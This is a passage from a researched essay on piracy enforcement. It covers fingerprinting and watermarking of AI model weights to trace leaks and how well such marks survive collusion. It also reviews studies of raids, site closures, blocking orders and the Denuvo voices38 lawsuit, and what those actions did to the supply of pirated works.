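Later papers reduced this constant. Blayer and Tassa tightened the proof and reached 85. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) reached 23.79 with a scoring rule that also counts positions where the leaked copy has a 0, which reduces the example to about 2,960 marks. For very large groups the constant falls to about 4.93, and *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) puts it at 2 with better methods of reading the code. The proofs also call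 for more marks than are usually needed. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough, which would mean about 1,000 marks in the example.

Blayer and Tassa suggest using even fewer marks by accepting a higher chance of missing the guilty. They argue that a false accusation is much worse than a missed pirate, and that pirates usually offend again. Caridi did, sending tapes for years. But this is a poor assumption for someone with access to a frontier AI model, who may need to leak only one file.

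### Identifying a model

A company that finds a suspicious model online first needs to know whether that model came from one of its own. It can often tell even if it never embedded an identifying mark, because training leaves distinctive patterns in the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that calculate a compact signature from the weights and compare it with the suspect model's. One method also estimates the probability of such a close match occurring by chance.

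*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) builds its signature from singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights amplifies different kinds of input. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), Tang, Wu and colleagues record how a model's internal representation of its input changes from layer to layer. They report that this signature still identifies a model after further training, compression or merging with another model.

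Such signatures are good evidence that a model was copied, but they are the same in every copy, so they can't show who leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) distinguishes proving ownership from identifying a recipient, which requires a different identifier in each copy.

### Marking each copy of the weights

A developer marks a copy by making small changes to its weights that should barely affect how well the model works. AI companies have already marked copies they shared, including one of a Mistral model that later leaked.

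An investigator who has the leaked file can read the mark from its weights. *LineageMark* (2026) puts several contributors' marks in one model. It combines many weights into a total and reads each bit from the total's sign, which small changes to individual weights rarely change. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives each licensee a separate mark. It applies to models made of many smaller networks, called experts, and the mark influences which experts the model uses.

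If the suspect model is available only through a website, the investigator has to ask it questions. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes a message in the model's choices between answers, with enough redundancy to recover the message even if some answers change.

In published tests, most marks survived further training:

- *From Bits to Beliefs* recovered its code every time, across all the models and training sets it tried.
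- *SEAL* (2025) read less than 1.51% of its bits wrongly.
- *EditMark* (2025) still extracted its marks more than 90% of the time after three passes through the training data, except from Qwen-7B, where the rate fell noticeably.
- In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly.

The marks also remained largely readable when researchers compressed the weights by storing each number less precisely. LineageMark's four marks were perfectly readable at 8 bits per weight and more than 90% readable at 4 bits. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) detected every mark at both levels, except in Gemma-2B at 4 bits with several users' marks, where the detection rate was 84%. The licensee marks for mixture-of-experts models were recoverable from the weights at 3 bits with all three compression methods tested, and at 2 bits with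 two of them.

These results come from the methods' own developers, and at least some of the models were small. Gemma-2B has about two billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. A partly damaged mark is also more useful for proving ownership than for naming a leaker, because an investigator has to show that the mark is closer to one person's than to anyone else's, not just that the match is too close to be chance.

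### Colluders with copies of a model

Holders of marked models can compare their copies too. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several parties train together and found that giving each party a different mark was not enough to trace colluders. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an idea much like Tardos's. It puts each fingerprint, a question paired with an unusual answer, in a random subset of the copies. When a suspect model gives that answer, every copy with that fingerprint gains a point, and a high score suggests that the copy was involved. The paper calculates that each copy needs at least 500 fingerprints on average to be secure against collusion.

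It is less clear whether a model can carry enough marks for a full tracing code. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing methods may have too little room for one. SEAL's longest reliable mark, 1,024 bits, is about a third of the length that Laarhoven and de Weger's proof requires for three colluders, though it is close to the length that Blayer and Tassa's simulations suggest is enough. Even that comparison favors SEAL, because the proofs assume that marks stay intact where the colluders' copies are identical, and further training can damage those marks.

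The paper on image models proposes a different defence. Its marks are designed so that colluders who combine any two copies get an unusable model.

### From the copy to the culprit

A mark identifies a copy, but the copy's intended recipient may not be the leaker. In December 2015, a pirated copy of Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* carried a mark that led to Andrew Kosove, co-head of a film company. An office assistant had signed for the disc, and Kosove said he had never seen it, according to The Next Web's *Pirated movie traced to Hollywood executive* (2015). Kosove denied any wrongdoing and cooperated with the FBI, Fortune (2015) reported.

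William Morarity, who put *The Revenant* online before its release, was not the intended recipient of the screener either. He copied it without permission while working on a studio lot, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A mark on that copy could have led investigators to the studio or the intended recipient, but they would still have had to work out who copied it.

A mark in a computer file also identifies only the account that downloaded it, not the person using the account. Justin Robbins let the leader of Pirates With Attitude use his password to enter Microsoft's network. If Microsoft had marked every download, the mark would have pointed to Robbins whether the file was downloaded by him, the group's leader, or a stranger who had stolen the password. To tell these cases apart, investigators need other evidence, such as login records and the contents of the employee's computer.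 If a hundred engineers use the same stored copy of a model, the mark does not even narrow the search to one account.

Tracing also begins only after someone finds the leaked copy, which may have spread widely by then. The U.S. Department of Justice said more than a million people downloaded *The Revenant* within six weeks. Boneh and Shaw expected the threat of detection to discourage leaks, which is plausible for employees who know their copies are marked. The threat is weaker for a thief who plans to run a stolen model in private, because investigators may never get a copy to examine.

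## What the raids did to the supply of new releases

A raid can reduce the supply of pirated works by removing people and servers, and by frightening other groups into stopping. It can frighten many more groups than the police could search, but the fear probably wears off before the lost people and servers are replaced. The most useful evidence comes from the weeks after two operations. In December 2001 a reporter asked Scene members what was happening, and in August 2020 a public database recorded how many releases appeared each day.

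### A standstill in December 2001

Eight days after the Buccaneer searches, an 18-year-old programmer told Lemos (2001), in *FBI raids cripple software pirates*, "Right now, every scene is at a standstill." He said the groups that released films on Video CD, a disc format popular in Asia, had stopped, so street sellers there had no new American films to subtitle. Members had good reason to stop, because nearly everyone agents had questioned was cooperating, according to a Customs spokesman, who said their information had led to almost a dozen further searches within days. The spokesman also said it was unclear what effect the raids had had.

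The standstill was already ending when the article appeared. According to Chandra, the group VISPER had released a game by 16 December, five days after the searches, with the message "We're Back". Members kept a running log online of which groups had temporarily disbanded and which were still releasing with "extreme precautions".

VISPER's message implies that the group had stopped, so it partly supports the programmer's account. But one game doesn't show that output was back to normal, and a single member could hardly have known what every group was doing. At most, these sources support a widespread pause, which some groups ended within a week.

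### The drop in August 2020

The raids on the Sparks film group are much better documented. Using data from Predb.org, which indexes Scene releases, TorrentFreak counted 1,944 new releases on Wednesday 19 August 2020. The raids began on Tuesday 25 August, and the next day the count was 168, 91% lower than a week earlier.

TorrentFreak's *‘Pirate’ Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021) gives totals for four whole weeks:

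| Week | New releases | Share of the pre-raid week | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raids | 12,776 | 100% | – |
| First full week after | 3,680 | 29% | 9,096 |
| Second full week after | 4,463 | 35% | 8,313 |
| January 2021 | 11,759 | 92% | 1,017 |

Over the two full weeks after the raids, the shortfall was 17,409 releases. The total loss was larger, because this figure excludes the week of the raids, when output fell the most, and the gradual recovery.

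Output fell in every category, and no new games or e-books appeared for several days, even though prosecutors had indicted only three people and Sparks released films. Arresting film pirates cannot have removed the people who cracked games. More likely, some groups lost topsites they shared, while others went quiet as a precaution. Operators shut down many topsites that the police had not touched, and releases began to fall on the Tuesday, when members had heard only rumours.

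The categories recovered at different speeds. Music groups published more than 800 releases on the Sunday after the raids, their highest daily total in two weeks, which suggests they had held back finished work and then released it together. The largest television category fell from 5,254 releases a week to 572, and had recovered to 4,913 a week by January. The television group TRUMP, which had been releasing dozens of shows a week, had still published nothing new by early September.

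TorrentFreak concluded that the raids had a major impact but not a lasting one. That seems right, though the comparison is rough because it uses only one week in August and one in January. The missing 8% could be lasting damage or ordinary variation. The totals also don't show how much time groups spent waiting for the danger to pass and how much they needed to rebuild servers.

### What a release count leaves out

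An episode of a quiz show counts the same as a $3,000 engineering program in a tally of releases. Before the 2020 raids, the largest television category alone made up 41% of all releases, so a recovery in the total is largely a recovery in television. A group like DrinkOrDie, which released nearly five programs a week, could vanish without visibly changing a total of 12,776, even if nobody else cracked the software it specialised in.

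The count of releases can also include the same film several times. *MagnetDB* (Seidenberger, Pursell and Maiti, 2025) describes Scene file names that record a video's resolution, format and language, along with labels such as "repack". If groups stop making the extra versions, the total falls but viewers can still get the film. The duplicate rule creates an error in the other direction, because the count before a raid misses the unreleased copies held by groups that lost the race to release first.

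It would be more useful for publishers to know how much a raid lengthened the time between a work going on sale and the first pirated copy appearing. Weekly totals don't measure this. The burst of music releases suggests that some of the works missing in 2020 were pirated late rather than never. A two-week delay could still be worth money to the maker of a new game, since some buyers won't wait for a pirated copy.

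The count also omits groups outside the Scene, which could have supplied some works while the Scene was quiet. In 2020 they evidently did not fill the gap, because a lack of new material was also noticeable on torrent and streaming sites.

A stable number of uploads can also hide changes in who is supplying the works. In *Investigating the Reaction of BitTorrent Content Publishers to Antipiracy Actions* (2013), Farahbakhsh, Cuevas and colleagues recorded uploads to The Pirate Bay, a large file-sharing index, shortly before and after the FBI closed the file-hosting site Megaupload in January 2012. The average number of people publishing there each day rose 14%, from 367 to 420, but daily uploads fell only slightly, from 1,334 to 1,314. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think publishers moved over from Megaupload and similar sites, while large publishers who ran their own private sites became more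 cautious and uploaded less.

### Separating a raid's effect from everything else

Décary-Hétu (2014), in *Police Operations 3.0*, used a stronger design, called an interrupted time series, to study police operations against the Scene. In such a study, a researcher takes regular measurements from long before and after an event, projects the earlier trend forward, and compares the projection with what happened. For weekly releases, a common version is

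releases in week *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − *T*) + error,

where *T* is the week of the raid and *D* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The starting level and weekly trend are *a* and *b*. The immediate jump or drop is *c*, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. A raid that scares groups for a month or two should give a negative *c* and a positive *d*.

Chandra cites Décary-Hétu as saying that police operations have had no effect on the quantity of warez released. Taken literally, this conflicts with the 2020 figures, at least for that raid, but the two are compatible if the statement is about lasting effects. At the pre-raid rate, the Scene would have published about 664,000 releases in a year, and the measured shortfall of 17,409 is less than 3% of that. A drop that size would be easy to miss in yearly data, though obvious in weekly data. Chandra's one-sentence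 summary gives no time period or margin of error, so it is better evidence against a permanent reduction than against a brief one.

Long-run comparisons can also mislead. *Explaining the rise and fall of the Warez MP3 scene* (Huizing and van der Wal, 2014) reports that the music part of the Scene grew exponentially from 1995 until 2004 or 2005 and then dwindled. Operations Fastlink and Site Down took place in April 2004 and June 2005, so a simple before-and-after chart would make them look very successful even if they did not cause the decline.

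In their insider account, Huizing and van der Wal attribute the decline to changes within the music groups. They argue that the technology and organisation that had helped the groups grow gradually wore away their communal spirit, and members began to treat each other more as they would in a market. Insiders may underrate the effect of fear, and the raids could have sped up a decline that had other causes, but the timing alone is not good evidence that the police caused the decline.

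Even a sudden stop in releases can be misleading. Danish police arrested four people on 28 August 2023 and a fifth on 22 November while investigating a network that shared films and television series. TorrentFreak's *Several Piracy-Related Arrests Spark Fears of High-Level Crackdown* found little change among groups releasing Danish material after the August arrests. But five such groups published their last releases between 21 and 23 November. Together they had published more than 5,300 since the spring, over half of them by one group, DKiDS.

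The arrest may have caused this, but one of the five groups made its last release the day before the arrest. Many groups with no obvious connection to Denmark also stopped on 21 November, and TorrentFreak suggested that the American Thanksgiving holiday might be part of the reason. The check took place only about a week after the arrest, too early to tell whether the groups had closed or were on holiday.

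### Why output can survive the loss of groups

Suppose that *n* groups could each release a given title, that each would manage it with probability *q*, and that their chances are independent. The title stays unreleased only if every group fails, which has probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one group releases it is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The table compares a popular title, which each group has a 30% chance of releasing, with an obscure one, which each group has a 2% chance of releasing. These percentages are illustrative rather than estimated.

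| Groups | Popular title (*q* = 0.3) | Obscure title (*q* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 4.0% |

If police closed ten of twenty groups, which would be an extraordinary success, the popular title would still appear 97.2% of the time, but the obscure title's chance of appearing would fall by nearly half. When *q* is very small, the formula is close to *n* × *q*, so removing one group lowers the chance by almost *q*. On this model, raids help makers of specialist software most and makers of hit games and films least. The raids on DrinkOrDie may therefore have helped some small software companies without visibly changing the totals.

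The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model, since members of different groups often depend on the same people and hear the same news. Suppose twenty groups all got their discs from the same five suppliers, and each supplier had a 30% chance of obtaining a given title. The chance of a release would be at most 83.2%, the figure for five sources. Arresting two of the suppliers would cut that maximum to 65.7%, while closing two of the groups might not change it.

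Fear is another common cause. If a scare stops every group at once with probability *s*, the chance of a release becomes

(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*),

which can never exceed 1 − *s*. On the day after the 2020 raids began, an *s* of about 0.9 would roughly reproduce the 91% fall even if no group had lost a member. As the scare fades, *s* returns to zero and the spare groups matter again. This fits the evidence from 2020 better than the simple formula, which can explain the recovery but not the collapse.

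Other departures from the model help the Scene. Chandra writes that groups keep their own databases of releases to avoid duplicating each other's work. Once a rival is gone, a group can release titles it would have dropped because the rival had released them first, which raises *q* for the survivors. New groups can also form, so *n* isn't fixed.

Groups are not equally capable either, which could matter a great deal. If one group has a 90% chance of releasing a title and nine others have a 10% chance each, there is a 96.1% chance that at least one of them releases it. Removing the leader lowers that to 61.3%, while removing one of the other nine barely changes it. The Justice Department believed that eight to ten groups supplied most pirated works. If that is true, it would be a good reason to look for such leaders.

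### Does a handful of groups supply everyone?

The MagnetDB dataset is the closest thing to a direct test. From December 2018 to September 2024, Seidenberger and colleagues ran a program that collected 28.6 million new torrents from the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Torrents are small files that people use to find and share larger ones. The researchers then matched video files to IMDb, a database of films and television, and read the name of the group that had prepared each file.

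Seidenberger and colleagues found that a few large groups dominate, alongside many small ones. They do not give the groups' shares, so the finding neither confirms nor refutes a claim about the top ten. The group named in a file may have re-encoded a work that somebody else released first. To avoid false matches, the researchers kept fewer than 2% of the video files, and these may not represent the rest. The data span the 2020 raids, so a researcher could use them to find out which groups disappeared and whether others took over their kind of work.

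For most release years, the dataset includes fewer than 5% of the titles listed in IMDb. Seidenberger and colleagues think groups concentrate on works in high demand and ignore most minor ones. If so, popular works have many potential sources and obscure ones have few or none, which is roughly the contrast between the table's two columns.

*Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven*, published in 2010, found that about 100 publishers accounted for two-thirds of the files and three-quarters of the downloads in its data from public sites. But 30% of all the content was fake, planted by anti-piracy agencies to frustrate downloaders or by criminals to spread malicious software. The genuine uploaders were also far downstream of the release groups, and one uploader might post the work of dozens of groups. The concentration is therefore some evidence about the targets for downstream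 enforcement, but very little about the number of first sources.

Network studies of the Scene point the other way. *Welcome to the scene* (Décary-Hétu, Morselli and Leman-Langlois, 2012) examined dealings between groups through the files they left behind. According to Chandra's summary of the results, the network was fairly dispersed, with some local clusters but no groups at its core. Most groups were short-lived, while those with the best reputations had released good work over long periods. These findings suggest that the Scene is used to groups closing, but they don't rule out a few dominant producers, since a group can produce a great deal without having many ties to others.

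Among individuals, access was more concentrated. Basamanowicz mapped a network of 32 Operation Copycat defendants, in which the seven people in the core held 21 of the 53 links to servers, or 40%. However, the links show who could log in to a server, not who supplied releases.

These studies support the idea that some groups and people matter much more than others, but none shows that the Scene could not replace its largest groups. The 2020 recovery is the best evidence that it could. Sparks allegedly released nearly every major studio film, yet five months after the raids, film releases had recovered without it.

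### Drug markets and attack services

Online drug markets recover even faster. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin payments to track trade after 24 markets closed between 2011 and 2019. Total trade across the remaining markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, 85% of the expected number of returning users were trading on another market. About two-thirds of the users who moved chose the same market.

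Police raids caused only nine of the 24 closures. Operators ran off with their customers' money in twelve others and closed voluntarily in three, so the averages don't isolate the effect of law enforcement. Users' accounts are similar, though. *Like aspirin for arthritis*, a study of forum posts about police crackdowns, found that users described a minor deterrent effect and mostly claimed to have changed markets or tactics.

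After the raids, release groups had to rebuild hidden servers and decide whom they could still trust. This probably explains why the Scene was still at about a third of its normal output in the second full week. By contrast, drug buyers and sellers can easily move to another market because they only need to find a website that is already open.

Services that sell denial-of-service attacks may be a closer comparison. For a few dollars a month, customers can use them to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, analysed five years of attack records and found that arresting and sentencing important people had little lasting effect, while taking down the services' infrastructure significantly reduced attacks. The 2020 raids on the Scene combined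 arrests with server seizures, so the release counts can't show which did more. But the fall in categories that Sparks never touched is easier to explain by the loss of servers than by three indictments.

The effects of infrastructure takedowns also wear off. In December 2022 police seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest attack services, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. When police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, every service came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed.

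Customers became more worried about getting caught, and some operators left the business. But police would have had to strike again every few weeks to keep attacks down, and their second strike had worked less well than the first.

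## Action at the source compared with action against distribution

An operation against piracy can have four aims: to prevent any unauthorised copy, to delay the first one, to reduce the number of people who use pirated copies, or to increase the number who pay. Action against distribution begins once a copy is out, so it can achieve only the last two. Action at the source could in principle achieve all four, but preventing every copy of a film or game on general sale is close to hopeless, because each customer receives something to copy. Delay is more realistic, and economists have tried to measure its value.

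### What a delay is worth

Ma and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy* uses data from a file-sharing site to compare films that leaked before release with films that leaked afterwards. Early leaks reduced revenue by 19.1% on average. Pirates copied both sets of films, so the figure measures the cost of an early copy rather than the cost of piracy as a whole. A film that would have earned $100 million with a late leak would earn about $81 million with an early one. The main doubt about such a comparison is that early leaks aren't random. Researchers can adjust for known differences between films, but not for everything that makes pirates want one film sooner than another.

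William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied games that use Denuvo, a copy-protection system that crackers find unusually hard to break. His sample was 86 games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Games*. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player numbers, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

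The study works because crackers broke some games quickly and others slowly, without an obvious pattern. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how soon a crack would appear, and TechSpot reports that popularity and genre did not predict it either. If the timing is close to random, the revenue of uncracked games indicates what the cracked games would have earned without a crack.

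WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports how the loss depends on timing. A crack in the week of release costs a game about 20% of its total revenue, a crack after six weeks costs 5%, and a crack after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. A simple curve, in which the loss halves every three weeks, fits these numbers:

loss = 20% × (1/2)^(*w*/3),

where *w* is the number of weeks between the release and the crack. This is an approximation to the reported results, not Volckmann's own model. It puts the loss at 12.6% for a crack after two weeks, so holding off a release-day crack for two weeks is worth about 7% of a game's revenue. The same two weeks are worth less than 1% once the game has been on sale for ten.

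The average loss across the sample was 15%, with a median of 20%. The press reports disagree about what these figures describe, with heise applying them to revenue in the first twelve weeks and TechSpot giving 15% as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected. The difference matters little if games earn most of their money early. Volckmann concluded that there is "little justification" for keeping Denuvo in a game beyond three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

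The curve also gives a rough value for a police raid. Suppose crackers normally break every game on its release day, and a raid stops them for two weeks. Games that come out during the pause go without a crack for one week on average, which saves about 4% of their revenue. But only about one in 26 of the year's games comes out in any given fortnight, so the industry saves only around 0.15% of its revenue for the year, though the raid might matter a lot to a publisher whose biggest game came out during the pause.

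That calculation overstates the benefit of raids, because many games would have gone without a crack for a while anyway. Volckmann measured delays caused by copy protection, not arrests. His results are a good argument for making the first copy hard to produce, but they support prosecuting the people who produce it only if prosecution causes similar delays.

### Suing a cracker without a name

Denuvo no longer delays pirates as reliably as it did in Volckmann's sample. Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that early in 2026 pirates began to play protected games on the day of release. They used a bypass that installs a driver in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks. Many players preferred traditional cracks, which alter the game and don't require them to switch off Windows security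 features. An anonymous cracker called voices38 supplied most of these cracks.

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in a federal court in California for circumventing its protection on at least 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that the company asked for damages and an order covering future games as well. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents large game publishers, then asked the US government to list voices38 as a notorious piracy market. Van der Sar's *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker ‘voices38’* reports that the association described voices38 as an essential source for torrent sites and for "repackers", who prepare cracked games for others to download.

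If the association is right, this is nearly an ideal case for action at the source, because a chain of distributors depends on one person with a rare skill. But Denuvo first had to find out who that person was. It obtained a court's permission to demand account details from Reddit, Discord and Valve, the company that runs Steam. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Reddit refused to provide anything and that the data from the other two did not identify the person. Someone had deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day the court approved the demands.

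Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo asked in late November for 90 more days to pursue email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and some cryptocurrency addresses. Meanwhile, voices38 kept releasing cracks. The infiltrations of the early 2000s worked partly because release groups had dozens of members who could be turned into witnesses, an option investigators don't have with a cracker who works alone.

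The suit may have deterred DenuvOwO, a separate group that also worked on Denuvo games. The group announced that it was stopping after Denuvo's parent company went to court to identify voices38 (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*). One group's retirement is weak evidence of deterrence, but it resembles what happened in 2020, when operators shut down topsites that police had not acted against.

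The number of cracks also overstates the damage. voices38 released five in one day in September, and a different cracker added *Far Cry 5*, but Notebookcheck notes that none of these games was new in 2026. On Volckmann's figures, a crack for a game that is several years old costs its publisher almost nothing. But the complaint also lists some newer games, including *007 First Light*, for which the timing of a crack would matter much more.

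### Closing the largest German streaming site

On 8 June 2011 German police shut down kino.to, a site that linked to about 21,000 films and 106,000 television episodes. Most of the video files were on other companies' servers. Kino.to received 79% of all visits to unlicensed streaming sites in Germany, so its closure was a strong test of action against distribution.

Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, followed the web browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom throughout 2011. Hardly anyone outside the German-speaking countries used kino.to, so the other three countries show what would probably have happened in Germany without the raid. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Germany:

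effect = (Germany after − Germany before) − (others after − others before).

The researchers applied this to the logarithm of one plus each person's weekly visits, so the results are approximately percentage changes. They also allowed trends to differ by country. Before the raid, the German and foreign groups had followed similar paths.

After kino.to closed, its former users made 27.2% fewer visits to piracy sites. The fall would have been about 79% or more if nobody had switched to another site, so users seem to have replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost visits. The fall was steepest in the first five weeks, then visits partly recovered.

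The reduction across the whole German sample was only 4.5%. This figure is an average that includes the 83% of people who had never visited kino.to, so it does not measure the fall in total piracy. Multiplying 27.2% by the 17% who had used the site gives nearly the same answer. Total visits probably fell by more at first, because regular users accounted for much of the traffic. By the end of the year, total visits had almost returned to their earlier level.

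News of the closure also advertised piracy to people who had not been using the site. Among Germans who had never visited kino.to, those who clicked on a news article about the raid increased their piracy visits by about 35%. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named other sites or assured readers they would not get into legal trouble. This result is based on only 100 people, who may have clicked because they were already looking for somewhere to watch films. Still, nearly half of the articles that people in the sample read mentioned alternatives, and only 11% warned of legal consequences.

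Aguiar and colleagues found no significant overall rise in licensed viewing. They measured it through visits to cinema websites, paid video services and Amazon's pages for films on disc, so they could have missed a small increase in sales. But people who had used only kino.to, and perhaps didn't know where else to look, visited cinema websites 2.6% more. Germany also had few attractive legal alternatives in 2011, and Netflix did not arrive there until 2014, so the same raid might have a larger effect on sales now.

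The sites that replaced kino.to were harder to attack, because police would have had to close several of them to affect as many viewers. A rival, movie2k.to, had about 55% of the market within four weeks. Then a new site, kinoX.to, immediately took 20%. After eight weeks, movie2k.to, kinoX.to and the other 17 sites combined each had about a third. The standard index of market concentration adds up the squares of the percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from around 6,500 before the raid to 2,000, and had risen only to about 3,000 by December.

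After the raid, courts sentenced six of kino.to's managers to prison, for up to four and a half years. The raid stopped them from running the site but left most of the video files online, and anyone starting a new site only had to collect the links again.

### Megaupload and blocking orders

Megaupload stored files that many other sites linked to, so closing it broke those links at once. Aguiar and colleagues summarise two studies of legal sales after the FBI shut it down in January 2012. Danaher and Smith associated the closure with an average rise of less than 10% in licensed digital and cinema revenues. Peukert and colleagues found that box-office revenue fell for films shown in only a few cinemas, probably because viewers of pirated copies had been recommending the films to others.

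Even so, the first result is the best evidence that closing one service can raise sales. Fear may have contributed. Within days two competing hosts that police had not touched, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting users download other people's uploads, which made the services useless for piracy, and many other hosts followed. Later, new file hosts entered the market faster than before the raid. Raids on the Scene led to much the same pattern of immediate retreat followed by new entrants.

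A blocking order leaves a piracy site running but requires internet providers to stop their customers from reaching it. Danaher and colleagues compared two rounds of British court orders, one against a single site and a second against several. According to Aguiar and colleagues, visits to paid streaming services rose only after the second round. After both rounds, visits to other piracy sites changed little or not at all, while more people visited services offering virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around a block.

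The difference makes sense because someone who loses one site can try the next, but when a dozen stop working on the same day, paying may be less trouble. A wide block also doesn't require police to find anybody. However, anyone willing to set up a VPN can get around every block at once. Determined users will do that, so blocking probably works best on casual viewers, who may also be the most willing to pay.

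### Distribution that expects to lose parts

Kino.to and Megaupload were large, visible targets. Pirates on the messaging service Telegram now spread the same work over many small channels. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,057 such channels between December 2023 and January 2026. The channels offered 19,033 films and series, and their posts had more than 4.85 billion views.

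The researchers first examined 74 established channels by hand. In 579 posts the video was on Telegram itself, in files of up to 2 gigabytes, so the operators needed no server of their own. Another 642 posts sent users to a second channel, and in 128 cases users had to pass through several channels before they reached a file. Some intermediate channels were only indexes, and some final ones held a single series, so removing any one of them broke only a small part of the network. In 54 posts the operators named a backup channel and told subscribers to join it.

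Other posts linked to outside storage services, mostly obscure ones rather than the well-known services earlier pirates had favoured. Only nine links led to torrents.

These precautions suggest that operators expect removals, and removals do happen. Of the 642 links to other channels, 184 no longer worked when the researchers tried them. Gyawali and colleagues also built a tool that finds new piracy channels and prepares evidence for reports to Telegram. It helped remove 524 channels and 71 bots in 61 days, with little effort compared with an international raid. But the number of closed channels, like the number of arrests, doesn't measure how much people watch, and operators can open a new channel in minutes.

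The researchers estimate that rights holders lost at least $17.49 billion. That is about $3.60 a view, close to the price of renting a film. Like the retail values used in the court cases, the estimate is a better measure of scale than of lost sales.

### Is one escaped copy enough?

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, gives the classic reason to think that neither approach can succeed. It uses "darknet" for all the networks and technologies that people use to share copyrighted files, including discs passed between friends. The argument starts by assuming that some of the people who receive any widely sold work will be able to copy it, that people will copy the works they want if they can, and that fast connections link people to each other.

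Copy protection fails once a single customer breaks it, because that person can share the cracked copy with people who could never have broken it themselves. Closing a site doesn't remove the copies its users already have. Biddle and colleagues thought that legal pressure could break up large networks with a central index, but that files would still pass between small private groups because many people belong to more than one. They advised companies to compete with piracy on price and convenience rather than rely on stronger protection.

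The evidence since then supports the claim that copies survive. No operation described so far permanently removed a popular work from circulation. But the argument is much weaker as a prediction of harm, because a copy does little damage unless people can find, trust and use it at a time when they would otherwise have paid for the original.

The effect of a pirated copy depends on more than its availability, and timing is the clearest example. A crack on release day costs the publisher about a fifth of the revenue, while a crack after twelve weeks costs almost nothing, though both make the game equally available. Difficulty of use also matters. When pirates could bypass Denuvo through the kernel, some players still waited for a traditional crack because they did not want a stranger's software to have that much control over their computers. Searching can be risky too, since three in ten files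 in one large sample from public file-sharing sites were fakes.

These obstacles are smallest for popular works. Kino.to offered about ten links for each film, and on a similar site the typical work had 48. Kino.to's users found substitutes within weeks of its closure. An obscure film or a specialist program may have only one or two working sources, so closing a site could make it unobtainable for most people even though copies still exist. One unauthorized copy is enough to make further copying possible, but other people have to do a good deal of work before it replaces many sales.

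### The two approaches side by side

The table lists the better-documented operations. The figures for the 2020 raids come from TorrentFreak's counts of Scene releases, and those for Megaupload and blocking come from the summaries by Aguiar and colleagues.

| Action and target | Size of effect | Duration | Known cost | What moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: Sparks and shared topsites, 2020 | New releases down 91% at first, and 65% in the second full week | Almost recovered after five months | Legal requests to 18 countries, two US convictions | Some groups published held-back work later |
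| Source: lawsuit against voices38, 2026 | One other group stopped, but voices38 did not | Case continuing | More than two months without a name | Not measured |
| Downstream: kino.to, 2011 | Its users' piracy visits down 27%, no clear rise in licensed viewing | Strongest for five weeks | Police raid, six prison sentences | About two-thirds of visits, to rival sites |
| Downstream: Megaupload, 2012 | Licensed film revenues up by less than 10% | Not reported | International police operation | Uploaders moved to other sites, and more new hosts opened |
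| Downstream: blocking one British site | No rise in visits to paid services | Not reported | Court order, work by internet providers | More visits to VPN services |
| Downstream: blocking many British sites | More visits to paid services | Not reported | Court orders, work by internet providers | More visits to VPN services |
| Downstream: Telegram removals | 524 channels and 71 bots removed | 61 days of reporting | Automated detection, then review | Backup channels were ready |

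The 91% drop is in new works offered to everyone, while the 27% drop is in visits by one site's former users, so the two are not directly comparable. Those users could still watch nearly everything ever released. A total halt in new releases might barely change what people watch in the following week, and it would matter mainly to the owners of the missing works.

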